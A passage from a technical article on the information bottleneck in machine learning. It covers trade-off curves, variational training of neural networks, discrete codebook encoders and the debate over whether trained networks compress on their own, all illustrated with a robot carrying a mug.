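The same thing happens when training neural networks. Wu and colleagues trained networks under an approximate bottleneck to tell handwritten zeros from ones, with a fifth of the labels flipped. Below β = 3.25 the networks did no better than random guessing, and above it accuracy rose sharply. With more label noise the threshold could be around 500. Further jumps follow as β increases. *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning* (2020) shows that at each jump the representation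 gains the component of the observation most correlated with the target among those it doesn't yet contain.

### The curve, and what happens at large β

*Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) uses the term "information curve" for a plot of the most information about the target that any code can keep at each level of complexity. The curve is rising and concave, and it separates what is achievable from what is not. Its slope at the solution for a given β is 1/β. In the mug task, the curve starts at the origin with a slope of 0.32 (1/3.125), reaches 0.266 bits at a complexity of 1.5 bits, and is flat from there to 4 bits. The slope of such a curve is at most one, because I(Z;Y) never exceeds I(X;Z), so Tishby and colleagues cannot be right that it is infinite at the origin.

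The point where the curve becomes flat is the minimal sufficient statistic, and the objective approaches it as β grows. To see why, let C be the complexity of the minimal sufficient statistic (1.5 bits for the mug). The best code at a given β scores at least as well as this statistic, which gives

I(X;Z) + β [I(X;Y) − I(Z;Y)] ≤ C

The bracket is the information about the target that the best code loses. It can't be negative, so the code never uses more than C bits, and the missing information is at most C/β. As β grows, the missing information goes to zero, so in the limit the code is sufficient. It still uses at most C bits, so it is also minimal.

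Irrelevant detail disappears at a much lower β than that. The observation enters the encoder equation only through p(y|x), so two states with the same chance of "slow down" get the same codeword probabilities at any β. A solution therefore contains no information about the tablecloth even at β = 4. The compression term also lets a code merge states whose chances differ only slightly, which exact sufficiency would keep apart. When the two kinds of mixed state have chances of 0.51 and 0.5, a code that fully separates them beats the three-valued count only when β exceeds about 14,000.

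### When the target is a function of the observation

The person in the mug task is undecided in half the states. Suppose instead that they say "slow down" exactly when the mug is full and the laptop is near. The target is then a function of the observation, Y = f(X), as in most classification datasets, where each picture has one correct label. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) shows that in this case varying β no longer explores the trade-off between compression and prediction.

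The entropy of this person's answer is 0.811 bits, and a code that copies the answer carries 0.811 bits about the input and 0.811 bits about the answer. No code can carry more information about the answer than about the input, so the information curve rises with slope one until it reaches 0.811 bits and is flat afterwards. Sending nothing is best for any β below 1, and copying the answer is best for any β above 1. At β = 1, all points on the sloping line are equally good, so no value of β singles out a code that carries, say, 0.4 bits about the input.

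Any β above 1 will therefore give a designer the smallest code that loses nothing, but this also makes it hard to get coarser summaries by lowering β. Kolchinsky and colleagues prove that approximately the same problem occurs when the target is nearly a function of the observation.

They fix this by squaring the complexity term and minimizing I(X;Z)² − β I(Z;Y). (They write an equivalent form with β on the complexity term instead.) On the sloping line, I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y) both equal some number r, and r² − βr is smallest at r = β/2. At β = 0.8, r is therefore 0.4 bits, and it rises smoothly with β until the solution reaches the full copy at about 1.6.

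However, a point on the curve can represent a useless code. An encoder that transmits the person's answer but randomly replaces it with a blank half the time uses 0.406 bits and keeps 0.406 bits of relevant information, which is optimal for its size. For a task with a thousand image categories, a sensible compressed code would merge border collies with golden retrievers and keep both apart from teapots. Kolchinsky and colleagues show that for any such code on the curve, there is a code that inserts blanks at random and has the same two information values, so the objective scores them equally.

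They tested this by training a network on handwritten digits with a noisy hidden layer of two units. The ordinary objective produced only three kinds of solution: an uncompressed one, one with a compact cluster for each digit, and one with everything in a single cluster. The squared objective produced ten clusters, then six, three and one as compression increased. But the digits in a cluster had nothing obvious in common. In one run with three clusters, 1 and 7 each had their own cluster and the other eight digits shared the third. Other runs at the same setting grouped the digits differently. Squaring the complexity term let them control how much the network kept but not which digits it merged.

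### Putting the person's representation in the place of Y

Bobu and colleagues' alignment measure, which combines squared recovery error with a penalty on dimensions, turns out to be closely related to the bottleneck. Let X be the robot's observations, Z its representation φ_R, and the target the person's representation φ_H. The bottleneck then minimizes

I(X;Z) − β I(Z;φ_H)

The information term is H(φ_H) − H(φ_H|Z), and the robot's designer can't change H(φ_H). Now take any decoder q(φ_H|z), which turns the robot's representation into a probability distribution over the person's. Its average log loss, the average of −log q(φ_H|z), is at least H(φ_H|Z), because the excess is a KL divergence and can't be negative. So

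I(Z;φ_H) ≥ H(φ_H) − average of [−log q(φ_H|z)]

This holds for every decoder, including one that predicts a Gaussian centred on the linear translation Fᵀz, with a fixed variance σ² in each direction. In natural logarithms, its log loss is ‖Fᵀz − φ_H‖² / 2σ² plus a constant. Substituting this into the objective gives

I(X;Z) − β I(Z;φ_H) ≤ I(X;Z) + (β/2σ²) · average ‖Fᵀz − φ_H‖² + constant

Minimizing the right side minimizes the average recovery error plus 2σ²/β times the complexity. This is the alignment measure with an average over states instead of a sum, and I(X;Z) in place of the number of dimensions. It also gives some meaning to the weight λ, which had no natural scale. λ now depends on how large an error the decoder treats as noise, set by σ, and on how much weight the objective gives to information about φ_H, set by β.

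The derivation assumes that φ_H takes continuous values, such as distances and angles. For yes/no facts, the decoder would predict probabilities, and log loss would replace squared error. More importantly, the inequality works in only one direction. A small recovery error guarantees that the representation contains the information, but a large error may only mean that a linear translator can't extract it.

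The mug task shows how the two measures can give different results. As before, φ_H is fullness and nearness, each coded as +1 or −1, and the recovery errors are sums over the 16 states.

| Robot's representation | Dimensions | I(X;Z) | I(Z;φ_H) | Linear recovery error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything observed | 4 | 4 bits | 2 bits | 0 |
| Fullness and nearness | 2 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 |
| Fullness, and whether the two facts agree | 2 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 16 |
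| How many of the two conditions hold | 1 | 1.5 bits | 1.5 bits | 16 |
| All 16 states numbered in order | 1 | 4 bits | 2 bits | 16.9 |

The pair is a function of the robot's observation, so the target is deterministic. Any β above 1 gives a code with exactly two bits, and lowering β never yields a principled partial version. This is the right result for a designer who wants all of φ_H and nothing more, provided a person can use the two-bit code.

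### Dimensions and bits

The numbered states show that limiting dimensions doesn't limit bits, and the alignment measure rules these states out only because its translator is linear. Packing everything into one number still takes 4 bits, the same as the full observation. In this respect the bottleneck is closer to what minimality was supposed to mean, because it counts information about the tablecloth wherever the robot stores it.

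A representation can also have many dimensions but carry little information. A robot could copy the three-valued count into fifty dimensions without adding any bits, and only the dimension penalty would discourage this. Fifty dimensions may well be worse for a person who has to look at the stored values.

Counting bits is also harder when values are continuous. *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2018) proves that for a deterministic network with continuous inputs and many common activation functions, I(X;Z) is infinite for almost every choice of weights. This is true even of a one-dimensional layer, because a real number with unlimited precision can record unlimited detail. I(X;Z) becomes finite if the network adds noise to its representation.

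### Codes that a person can't read

The code in the third row of the table stores whether the mug is full and whether the two facts agree (both hold or neither does). The laptop is near if the mug is full and the facts agree, or if the mug is empty and they disagree. The code is therefore a relabelling of the pair, with the same 2 bits of complexity and the same 2 bits about φ_H. The bottleneck objective scores both the same at every β, although finding out whether the laptop is near now requires combining two values instead of reading one.

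The same holds for any invertible relabelling, because mutual information depends only on which observations share a codeword and with what probability. The objective therefore does not favour a readable code over an unreadable one. *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck* shows why one might want this invariance anyway.

 That 2019 paper argues that a feature shouldn't count as more or less robust just because someone has re-expressed it.

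Amjad and Geiger see the invariance as a defect in a training objective. They compare pairs of networks with identical scores. In one pair, a threshold at ½ separates the classes in the first network's output, while the second network's output needs a more elaborate rule. In another pair, a little noise in the input makes one network misclassify an example but not the other. They conclude that it may be better to penalize the undesirable properties directly than to repair the bottleneck. They also attribute the good results of bottleneck-trained networks to changes researchers made to get the method working, such as adding noise or including the decision rule in the objective.

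Including a decision rule restricts the decoder. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turn this idea into a general measure. Let V be the set of predictors that the receiver is able to use. H_V(Y|Z) is the lowest average log loss that any of them achieves when predicting Y from Z, and H_V(Y) is the lowest they achieve without seeing Z. The usable information is the difference:

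I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z)

If V contains every possible predictor, usable information is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with Gaussian errors of a fixed size, it is the variance that a linear regression explains. So if the features are centred on zero, Bobu and colleagues' recovery error measures, up to a constant, the information usable by a receiver that can only form weighted sums.

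Xu and colleagues' main example is an encrypted message. It has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text does, because unlimited computation could decipher it, but a reader without the key gets almost nothing from it. Decrypting the message creates usable information, whereas by the data processing inequality, no processing can create mutual information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) similarly points out that a representation that encodes the target in a highly nonlinear way can have high mutual information with it but low usable information.

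The code that stores fullness and agreement is a simple example of this. It holds one full bit about nearness, but a receiver limited to weighted sums cannot use any of it, because neither stored value is correlated with nearness on its own. Replacing I(Z;φ_H) with usable information would make the bottleneck favour the plain pair.

This narrows the choice of code but doesn't settle it. Suppose the robot stores the sum of the two ±1 values and their difference. A linear translator recovers both facts perfectly, so this code scores the same as the plain pair, even though a person would see "2 and 0" instead of "full, near". The set V is meant to describe the receiver, and a linear map describes a person only crudely. Nobody would find fifty arbitrary numbers readable just because some weighted sum of them gives the distance to the laptop.

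### Spurious features

Suppose again that the tablecloth is white in every training scene with a laptop nearby, and blue in all the others. One code counts how many of "full" and "near" are true of a scene, and another counts how many of "full" and "white" are true. The two counts are equal in every training scene. Both codes therefore use 1.5 bits and keep 0.266 bits about the person's answer, and no objective computed from these scenes alone could distinguish them. Later the robot works in a kitchen where the cloth is white half the time, whether or not a laptop is nearby. There the code based on nearness still keeps 0.266 bits about the answer, while the one based on colour keeps 0.06.

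A bottleneck removes the tablecloth's colour from the representation when the colour is irrelevant to the target in the training data, but not when the two are spuriously correlated. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) describes the case for compression as a heuristic argument about nuisances, which are by definition independent of the target. Achille and Soatto's bound is also about nuisances, so neither the argument nor the bound covers a colour that is correlated with the target in training.

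Sufficiency can even require a spurious feature. If the robot often fails to detect the laptop, and the cloth's colour correlates with the laptop's presence, the colour adds information about the person's answer that the robot's other readings lack. A sufficient representation of the training data must then include the colour.

One reply is to collect data from several environments. In one kitchen, the cloth might be white in 90 per cent of scenes with a laptop nearby and 10 per cent of scenes without one, while in a second kitchen the figures might be 60 and 40 per cent. With a full mug and a white cloth, the chance of "slow down" is 0.86 in the first kitchen and 0.74 in the second, but with a full mug and a laptop nearby it is 0.9 in both. Invariant risk minimization uses this difference by training a model to find a representation on which the same predictor is best in every environment.

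Ahuja and colleagues examine when that works.

*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) discusses two versions of a dataset of handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label in training but not in testing. In one version, the labels are noisy, and colour carries information about them that the digit's shape lacks. The invariance method did 50 per cent better than ordinary training on this version. In the other version, shape alone determines the label, as in most human-labelled datasets, and the method did no better than ordinary training.

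A two-feature example illustrates the second result. The label equals a relevant feature a, which is 0 or 1, and a spurious feature b matches a more than half the time. A classifier predicts 1 when a + 0.5b is greater than 0.75. It makes no mistakes in any training environment, so it passes the invariance test, and adding more environments doesn't rule it out. But if b later takes the value 2 when a is 0, the sum is 1 and the classifier gets the label wrong.

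The total takes four values when b has a weight of 0.5 and only two when b has a weight of zero, so a penalty on the information in the total favours ignoring b. The paper proves that invariance and a form of bottleneck constraint together succeed both when the relevant features determine the label and when they are only partly informative. The proofs cover linear models, and for classification they also require that the relevant features take no new values after training. So a bottleneck can help to remove a spurious feature, but only if the feature's relation to the target varies in the data, or at least if the spurious and relevant features sometimes differ.

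Another approach is to ask people to label φ_H itself, so the robot learns from "the laptop is near" as well as from "slow down". This separates the two kinds of mixed state, but it doesn't necessarily solve the tablecloth problem. If every labelled scene with a laptop has a white cloth, colour also predicts the label "near" perfectly.

Someone must still show the person a scene that breaks the link between colour and nearness, such as a full mug on a white cloth with no laptop nearby. If the robot asks only for a reaction, the colour-based code predicts "slow down" with probability 0.9 and the nearness-based code with probability 0.5, so one answer doesn't settle which code is right. One accurate label, "the laptop is not near", rules out colour as a stand-in for nearness.

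## How neural networks are trained under a bottleneck

The algorithm that solved the mug task visits all 16 states on every round, but it could not visit every possible image. A picture from MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, each with 256 possible shades of grey, so there are about 10^1,888 possible pictures. To find the overall distribution of codes, p(z), the algorithm would have to average the encoder's output over all of them, weighted by how often each picture occurs, and nobody knows those frequencies. The distribution of labels given a code, p(y|z), needs a similar average. The algorithm would have to recompute both distributions every time the encoder changed.

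Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) point out in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* that the exact calculation is practical when all the variables are discrete, as in the mug task, or when they are jointly Gaussian. For other cases, they replace the two unknown distributions with ones that a computer can evaluate. This gives a variational bound, a computable quantity known to lie above or below the mutual information.

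### One bound from below and one from above

The bound on I(Z;Y) is the one that linked the bottleneck to Bobu and colleagues' alignment measure. For any decoder q(y|z),

I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) − average of [−log q(y|z)]

The decoder is a second neural network that predicts the label from the code, and the average is its ordinary classification loss.

For I(X;Z), we replace p(z) with a fixed distribution r(z), called the prior, which is usually a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. For any observation and code,

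log [p(z|x)/r(z)] = log [p(z|x)/p(z)] + log [p(z)/r(z)]

Averaging both sides over observations and their codes gives

average KL(p(z|x)‖r(z)) = I(X;Z) + KL(p(z)‖r(z))

The last term can't be negative, so the left side is an upper bound on I(X;Z). This bound is also easy to compute, because it compares the encoder's output for one observation at a time with a distribution the designer has chosen.

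Putting the two together, the network minimizes

average KL(p(z|x)‖r(z)) + β · average of [−log q(y|z)]

This is at least I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y) plus the constant βH(Y). Tavakoli and Bose (2026) explain in *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?* that the two are equal exactly when the decoder matches the true p(y|z) and the prior matches the true p(z). Alemi and colleagues put β on the KL term instead, so their β = 0.001 corresponds to β = 1,000 here.

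The method was still in use in 2025, when *Visual Instruction Bottleneck Tuning* applied the same two bounds to language models that take images as input, with separate priors for the visual and textual parts of the code.

### The training loop

The encoder doesn't output a code directly. It outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each dimension of the code, and the code is a random draw from that Gaussian. One training step goes as follows:

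1. Run a batch of observations through the encoder to get μ and σ for each.
2. Draw a random number ε from a standard Gaussian for each dimension and set z = μ + σε.
3. Run z through the decoder and compute the log loss on the correct label.
4. Compute the KL divergence between the encoder's Gaussian and the prior, and add β times the log loss.
5. Compute the gradient of the total and use it to update the encoder and decoder together.

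Step 2 is known as the reparameterization trick. Writing the draw as z = μ + σε confines the randomness to ε, which doesn't depend on the network, so z has simple derivatives with respect to μ and σ. Sampling z directly from the Gaussian would give no such derivatives, and the decoder's errors couldn't be used to train the encoder. Alemi and colleagues note that one draw per observation is enough for an unbiased estimate of the gradient.

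For one dimension, the KL divergence from the standard Gaussian has a closed form, in natural-log units (nats):

KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

It is zero only when μ = 0 and σ = 1, where the code is pure noise. It grows as the mean moves away from zero and as the noise shrinks.

Suppose the target is whether the person wants the mug kept upright, which depends only on whether it is full. An encoder with a one-dimensional code gives every scene with a full mug μ = 1 and every scene with an empty mug μ = −1, with σ = 0.5 in both cases. The KL divergence for each scene is then

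½ (1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386) = 0.818 nats, or 1.18 bits

For a full mug, a draw of ε = −0.6 gives z = 0.7. The best decoder then assigns "keep upright" a probability of 0.996, for a log loss of 0.004 nats. At β = 10, the total loss is 0.818 + 0.037 = 0.855, nearly all from the KL term, so the update moves the mean toward zero and increases the noise. A draw of ε = −2.2 instead gives z = −0.1, and the decoder assigns "keep upright" a probability of only 0.31. The log loss now dominates, and the update moves the mean away from zero and reduces the noise. Over many draws, the encoder settles where the two effects balance.

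### How many bits the networks kept

On MNIST, Alemi and colleagues trained a network with a 256-dimensional code and a simple logistic regression decoder. Its error rate was 1.13 per cent at β = 1,000, compared with 1.38 per cent for a similar network without a bottleneck. They describe the gain as modest and don't claim that the method is the best regularizer available.

They also tested it on ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 categories, using features from an existing network. At β = 100, accuracy was 80.12 per cent with about 45 bits per image. With no penalty on the KL term, the figure rose above 10,000 bits and accuracy fell to 78.87 per cent. The bottleneck also made the network harder to fool. When an attacker altered 30 images to make the network see a soccer ball, the attack succeeded on 17 of them, compared with all 30 for a network without a bottleneck.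 (The other 13 images were still misclassified, just not as soccer balls.)

These bit counts are values of the upper bound, which can be loose. In the one-dimensional example, the bound is 1.18 bits, but the code can't hold more than 1 bit because it depends only on whether the mug is full. The true value of I(X;Z) is 0.91 bits. The other 0.27 bits are the divergence between p(z), which has one hump for full mugs and another for empty ones, and the prior, which has a single hump in the middle.

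The same applies to ImageNet on a larger scale. If the observation is one of a million images picked at random, a code can hold at most about 20 bits about which image it is. A figure of 45 bits therefore overstates that information by at least 25 bits, unless it is also meant to count information about photographs outside the dataset.

As far as the bound can show, the best-performing codes aren't close to minimal either. Naming one of ten digits takes 3.3 bits, but the best MNIST results came when the bound was between roughly 10 and 100 bits. Some of the excess is slack in the bound and some may be real detail about the images, but the bound can't separate the two.

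The other bound is loose when the decoder can't extract what the code contains. A useful side effect is that training then favours codes that suit the decoder. If the decoder is a separate logistic regression for each fact, training favours the plain "full, near" code over the one that stores fullness and agreement, much as a measure of usable information would.

### Collapse

If β is too low, the network may not learn to predict the target at all. With a 256-dimensional code, Alemi and colleagues found that the error rate rose sharply once β fell below about 100, because the code no longer had enough bits to distinguish ten digits. With a two-dimensional code, the network still classified well at β = 10, and the code collapsed only at a lower β.

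The exact objective can't explain these thresholds, because when every picture has one correct label, its optimum keeps all the label information at any β above 1. So the early collapse must come from the approximation or from the training process. One likely contributor is that training can stall at a code that carries no information, just as the exact algorithm could. If μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every picture, the KL term is at its minimum, and the decoder does best by ignoring the code. Once it does, no gradient pushes the encoder to put information back.

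If the KL term is close to zero and the log loss is no better than guessing from the labels' overall frequencies, the code may not contain the information needed to predict the labels. A high log loss alone doesn't show this, because the code might contain the information in a form the decoder can't use.

### The β-VAE

The loss of a variational autoencoder (VAE) is its reconstruction error plus the same KL term. The β-VAE multiplies the KL term by a weight β, so here a larger β means more compression. Setting β = 1 gives the ordinary VAE. Alemi and colleagues derive this loss from an unsupervised version of the bottleneck, and *Extreme Blind Image Restoration via Prompt-Conditioned Information Bottleneck* (2025) derives it by setting Y = X.

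In a VAE, the prior and decoder define a model of how data arise, and the encoder approximates that model's inverse. The variational bottleneck instead starts from the encoder, and the prior and decoder approximate distributions that follow from it.

When Y = X, the target is a function of the observation, so the optimal code under the exact objective jumps from carrying no information to copying the observation completely at β = 1 (with β again multiplying the target information). The β-VAE does produce codes of intermediate detail, but only because its decoder and prior are limited. For example, if the decoder is scored by squared error, encoding a picture's overall brightness lowers the error more than encoding a faint texture, so brightness survives more compression. A β-VAE therefore keeps whatever lowers reconstruction error most per bit, whether or not it matters to people.

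### The conditional entropy bottleneck

The fixed prior charges the encoder for keeping different labels apart, even though the label is exactly what the code should contain. The conditional entropy bottleneck, which Ian Fischer (one of Alemi's co-authors) introduced in 2019, charges only for information beyond the label. In its 2020 form, as *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) describes it, the objective is to minimize

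I(X;Z|Y) − γ I(Z;Y)

Because the code depends on the label only through the observation, I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y). The objective is therefore the ordinary bottleneck with β = 1 + γ. The 2019 version, which had no γ, corresponds to β = 2. The new form would be equivalent to the ordinary bottleneck if the quantities could be computed exactly.

The bound differs in that the network learns a separate prior r(z|y) for each label, and the penalty becomes the average of KL(p(z|x)‖r(z|y)). In the mug example, training can give the prior for "keep upright" a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the other prior a mean of −1 and the same standard deviation. The penalty then drops from 1.18 bits to zero, which is correct because the code contains nothing about the scene except the label. The priors require the label only during training.

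*Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* reports that Fischer's method compared favourably with the earlier one in experiments, and suggests that its extra flexibility may be the reason. *Robust Representation Learning for Spiking Neural Networks based on Conditional Information Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same idea to spiking networks, whose units communicate by pulses, and learns a prior for each class. It notes that the bound is tight only when the learned prior matches the actual distribution of codes for that class, so a poorly trained prior makes the bound loose again.

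Other work changes the bound on the target information. *Observations Meet Actions* (2025) replaces the decoder with a contrastive loss, which trains the network to give similar codes to things that belong together and different codes to things that don't. This avoids reconstructing labels, but the paper describes the combined objective as an approximation to the bottleneck, whereas the standard version is a strict bound.

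### Choosing the weight

Many designers still choose β by trial and error. *EIB-Net* (2026), a detector of AI-generated images, was tested at β = 100, 1,000 and 10,000 in the convention used here. Accuracy was highest at 1,000, at 97.17 per cent, and less than half a percentage point lower at the other two values, so the choice hardly mattered for that task.

Several methods set the weight automatically. *L-VAE* (2025) learns the weight of a β-VAE during training. It also describes an earlier method, ControlVAE, in which a controller raises or lowers the weight whenever the KL term misses a target value. The designer still has to choose that target and the controller's settings.

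In *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026), the designer first specifies how much information about the target the code must keep. A hypothesis test then checks whether each candidate trade-off weight meets this requirement, and the final weight is chosen from those that pass.

None of these methods can determine how much detail is enough. *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal* (2026) shows that, at smooth points of the trade-off curve, choosing β is equivalent to choosing how much relevant information to give up. An automatic method can find the β that matches a stated budget, but the budget has to be set outside the method.

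Tavakoli and Bose take the budget as given and try to reduce the training needed to change it. Normally, each value of β requires training a new network. They instead train one encoder without any penalty, freeze it, and train only a small compressor and decoder for each β.

The idea comes from the Gaussian case, where the best code measures the same directions in the data at every β and changes only how strongly it transmits each one. It starts transmitting a direction whose correlation with the target is ρ when β passes 1/ρ², which is about 1.2 for a correlation of 0.9 and 4 for a correlation of 0.5.

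For other data, they prove that freezing the encoder causes no performance loss at any β if its output is sufficient for the target. If it isn't, the worst-case loss is at least the missing information, I(X;Y|F(X)), where F is the frozen encoder. They also prove a rather weak upper limit. With ten classes and 0.01 nats of missing information, it guarantees only that the loss stays below 0.41 nats, out of at most 2.3 nats of information about the label.

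The experiments covered four image datasets and eight values of β. The frozen encoder cut the estimated training computation by a factor of 7.7 and the actual training time roughly in half. Its average accuracy was 65.6 per cent, compared with 57.3 per cent for networks trained separately at each β. Most of this advantage came from strong compression, where the separately trained networks collapsed. At weak compression (β above about 28), the frozen encoder had lower log loss, but the separately trained networks did better on the full training objective when the four datasets were pooled. These results come from a single preprint and mainly support the method as a way to avoid collapse.

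### Codes from a finite list

The codes so far have been lists of continuous numbers, which are hard for a person to inspect. A discrete encoder can output only vectors from a finite set called a codebook, and each vector in it is called a prototype. A decoder can turn each prototype into a picture, so a person can look through the whole codebook.

Tucker, Levy and colleagues (2022), in *Trading off Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity in Emergent Communication*, introduced the vector-quantized variational information bottleneck (VQ-VIB) for agents that send each other messages. The encoder outputs a mean and variance and draws z from that Gaussian, exactly as before. It then replaces z with the nearest codebook vector, c, and passes c on. Training maximizes

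λ_U · utility − λ_I · ‖x − x̂‖² − λ_C · KL(p(z|x)‖r(z)) − ‖sg[z] − c‖² − α‖z − sg[c]‖² − ε

- Utility is the reward for the task, such as the receiving agent reaching the right place.
- ‖x − x̂‖² is the error when a decoder reconstructs the input from c. It measures informativeness, meaning how well a receiver can recover what the sender observed, whatever the task.
- The KL term limits complexity. Snapping z to a codebook vector can't add information, so I(X;C) ≤ I(X;Z), and the usual bound covers both.
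- The next two terms pull codebook vectors and encodings together. The symbol sg (stop-gradient) tells the training algorithm to treat the quantity in brackets as a constant. The first of the two terms therefore moves only the codebook vector, and the second moves only the encoding, with a weight of α = 0.25.
- The last term, ε, is a small penalty meant to favour codes that use fewer codebook vectors.

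Snapping z to the nearest vector c has no useful derivative, because a small change in z usually leaves c the same. Tucker and colleagues use a straight-through estimator, which takes the gradient computed at c and applies it to z as if the snapping hadn't happened.

The method includes ε because several codes can be equally good under the bottleneck while using different numbers of codebook vectors. The *Supplementary Material for Trading off Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity in Emergent Communication* explains that penalizing the entropy of the messages would favour the smallest vocabulary, but the snapping step makes this entropy hard to calculate. The method therefore uses an approximate entropy, based on the distances from z to the codebook vectors, with a weight of only 0.05.

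Collapse is a risk here too. In a navigation task, Tucker and colleagues raised λ_C gradually during training. Agents using two competing discrete methods stopped communicating at the rate that worked for VQ-VIB, so the researchers raised λ_C half as fast for those methods.

### Choosing a prototype by distance

Peng, Tucker and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Guided Complexity-Controlled Abstractions*, changed where the randomness comes in. In their categorical variant, the encoder maps an input to a single point h, with no Gaussian noise. It then picks a prototype ζ_j at random, with probability proportional to exp(−‖h − ζ_j‖²). If the squared distances to two prototypes are 0.5 and 1.5, the nearer one has a probability of 73 per cent. If they are 0.5 and 4.5, it has 98 per cent. A differentiable approximation to random choice, called the Gumbel-softmax trick, lets gradients through. The encoder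 can also split h into several parts and pick a prototype for each, but with one part the objective to maximize is

λ_U · utility − λ_I · ‖x − x̂‖² − λ_H · H(ζ|x) − ‖sg[h] − ζ‖² − α‖h − sg[ζ]‖²

Utility now typically measures how well a third network classifies the input from its code. The reconstruction term and the two clustering terms serve the same purposes as in VQ-VIB. The new term is H(ζ|x), the entropy of the choice of prototype for a given input, averaged over inputs. The entropy is 0.84 bits for the 73/27 split and 0.13 bits for the 98/2 split. The model computes the probability of each prototype directly, so training can penalize the exact entropy rather than an approximation.

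### Penalizing entropy or penalizing complexity

The entropy penalty looks at first like a mistake. With Z as the chosen prototype,

I(X;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X)

The penalty reduces H(Z|X). If H(Z) stayed the same, this would increase the information the code carries about the input.

Peng and colleagues also tried a complexity penalty on the same model, using the KL divergence between the distribution over prototypes given the input and a uniform distribution over all C prototypes. This divergence equals log₂ C − H(Z|X) in bits, so penalizing it encourages random choices of prototype. The other penalty discourages them because H(Z|X) has the opposite sign.

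A small example shows what each one measures. The inputs are the four equally likely combinations of fullness and nearness, and the codebook has four prototypes.

| Code | Prototypes used | H(Z) | H(Z\|X) (entropy penalty) | I(X;Z) | 2 − H(Z\|X) (complexity penalty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype per combination | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| One for full, one for empty | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
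| Two for full, two for empty, chosen by coin toss | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always the same prototype | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Any of the four at random | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Only making the choice noisier reduces the complexity penalty, so this penalty pushes training toward the last row, where every prototype is in use but none carries any information. The entropy penalty rules out the noisy codes but doesn't distinguish among the three deterministic ones, so by itself it gives no reason to prefer two prototypes to four.

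In the appendix to their paper, Peng and colleagues follow models trained on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing. When the penalties began to rise, the categorical model and the original VQ-VIB both used many prototypes. As the entropy penalty increased, the categorical model merged different kinds of clothing into the same prototype, until it used one prototype for everything. The original VQ-VIB, trained with a rising complexity penalty, kept using many prototypes, but each became blurry because it could represent almost any input.

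The appendix documents this pattern but does not derive it from the objective. A plausible explanation is that an encoder's output changes gradually as pictures change, so whenever two prototypes are in use, some pictures fall about halfway between them and have high entropy. Moving the prototypes apart leaves fewer of these pictures, and dropping one prototype leaves none. Dropping one becomes worthwhile once the penalty outweighs the benefit of telling the two groups apart, and a prototype that the model rarely picks gets few updates that could bring it back.

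Because H(Z|X) is close to zero, I(X;Z) is nearly equal to H(Z), which can't exceed the logarithm of the number of prototypes in use. The entropy penalty therefore lowers complexity in practice by reducing that number.

To check that the entropy penalty was responsible, Peng and colleagues trained the categorical model with the complexity penalty instead. It adapted to new tasks less well than it had with the entropy penalty, and about as well as the original VQ-VIB. Adding an entropy penalty to the original VQ-VIB helped somewhat, but that model can only estimate the entropy, and the penalty didn't consistently reduce the number of prototypes.

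The codes in the second and third rows of the table both carry exactly one bit, but they are quite different to read. In the second row, one prototype means "full" and the other means "empty". In the third, a reader has to work out that the four prototypes form two pairs, each with a single meaning. The information bottleneck scores the two codes equally, while the entropy penalty favours the one with fewer prototypes.

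## Whether trained networks compress without being told to

The methods in the previous section all add a penalty to make a network drop information. The penalty would be unnecessary if ordinary training, which rewards only correct predictions, already produced minimal representations. In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby argued in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* that it does, and researchers have disagreed about the claim since.

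### The compression phase

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small networks on an artificial task with 12 yes/no inputs, which makes 4,096 equally likely patterns. The label was also yes/no and followed a symmetric rule, so a minimal sufficient representation only had to distinguish 64 groups of patterns. They tracked I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y) for every hidden layer Z during training.

Training had two phases. In the first few hundred passes through the data, the layers gained information about the label. In the thousands of passes after that, they lost information about the input, although the training objective had no term for compression. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this compression to stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which bases each weight update on a random batch of examples. They argued that once the network makes few errors, the updates are mostly noise, which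 gradually erases details of the input that the label doesn't depend on. The final layers lay close to the information curve. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby concluded that deep learning finds approximately minimal sufficient statistics, and that this is largely why it doesn't overfit.

When they trained on only 5 per cent of the patterns, however, the second phase also removed information about the label. They found that many different networks reached nearly the same two information values, and inferred that trying to interpret a single neuron can be meaningless. So even if networks compress automatically, people may not be able to interpret the resulting representations.

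Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment with the original code in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, an update of a 2018 conference paper. The original neurons used the tanh function, which squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. They then changed only this function, replacing it with the more common ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The compression phase disappeared, and information about the input rose throughout training. Larger networks trained on handwritten digits behaved the same way, except that the final layer, which did not use ReLUs, still compressed.

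They also trained tanh networks on all the data at once, which removes the randomness from the updates, and saw comparable compression. They found that either compression or generalization could occur without the other.

### Why the measurement decides the answer

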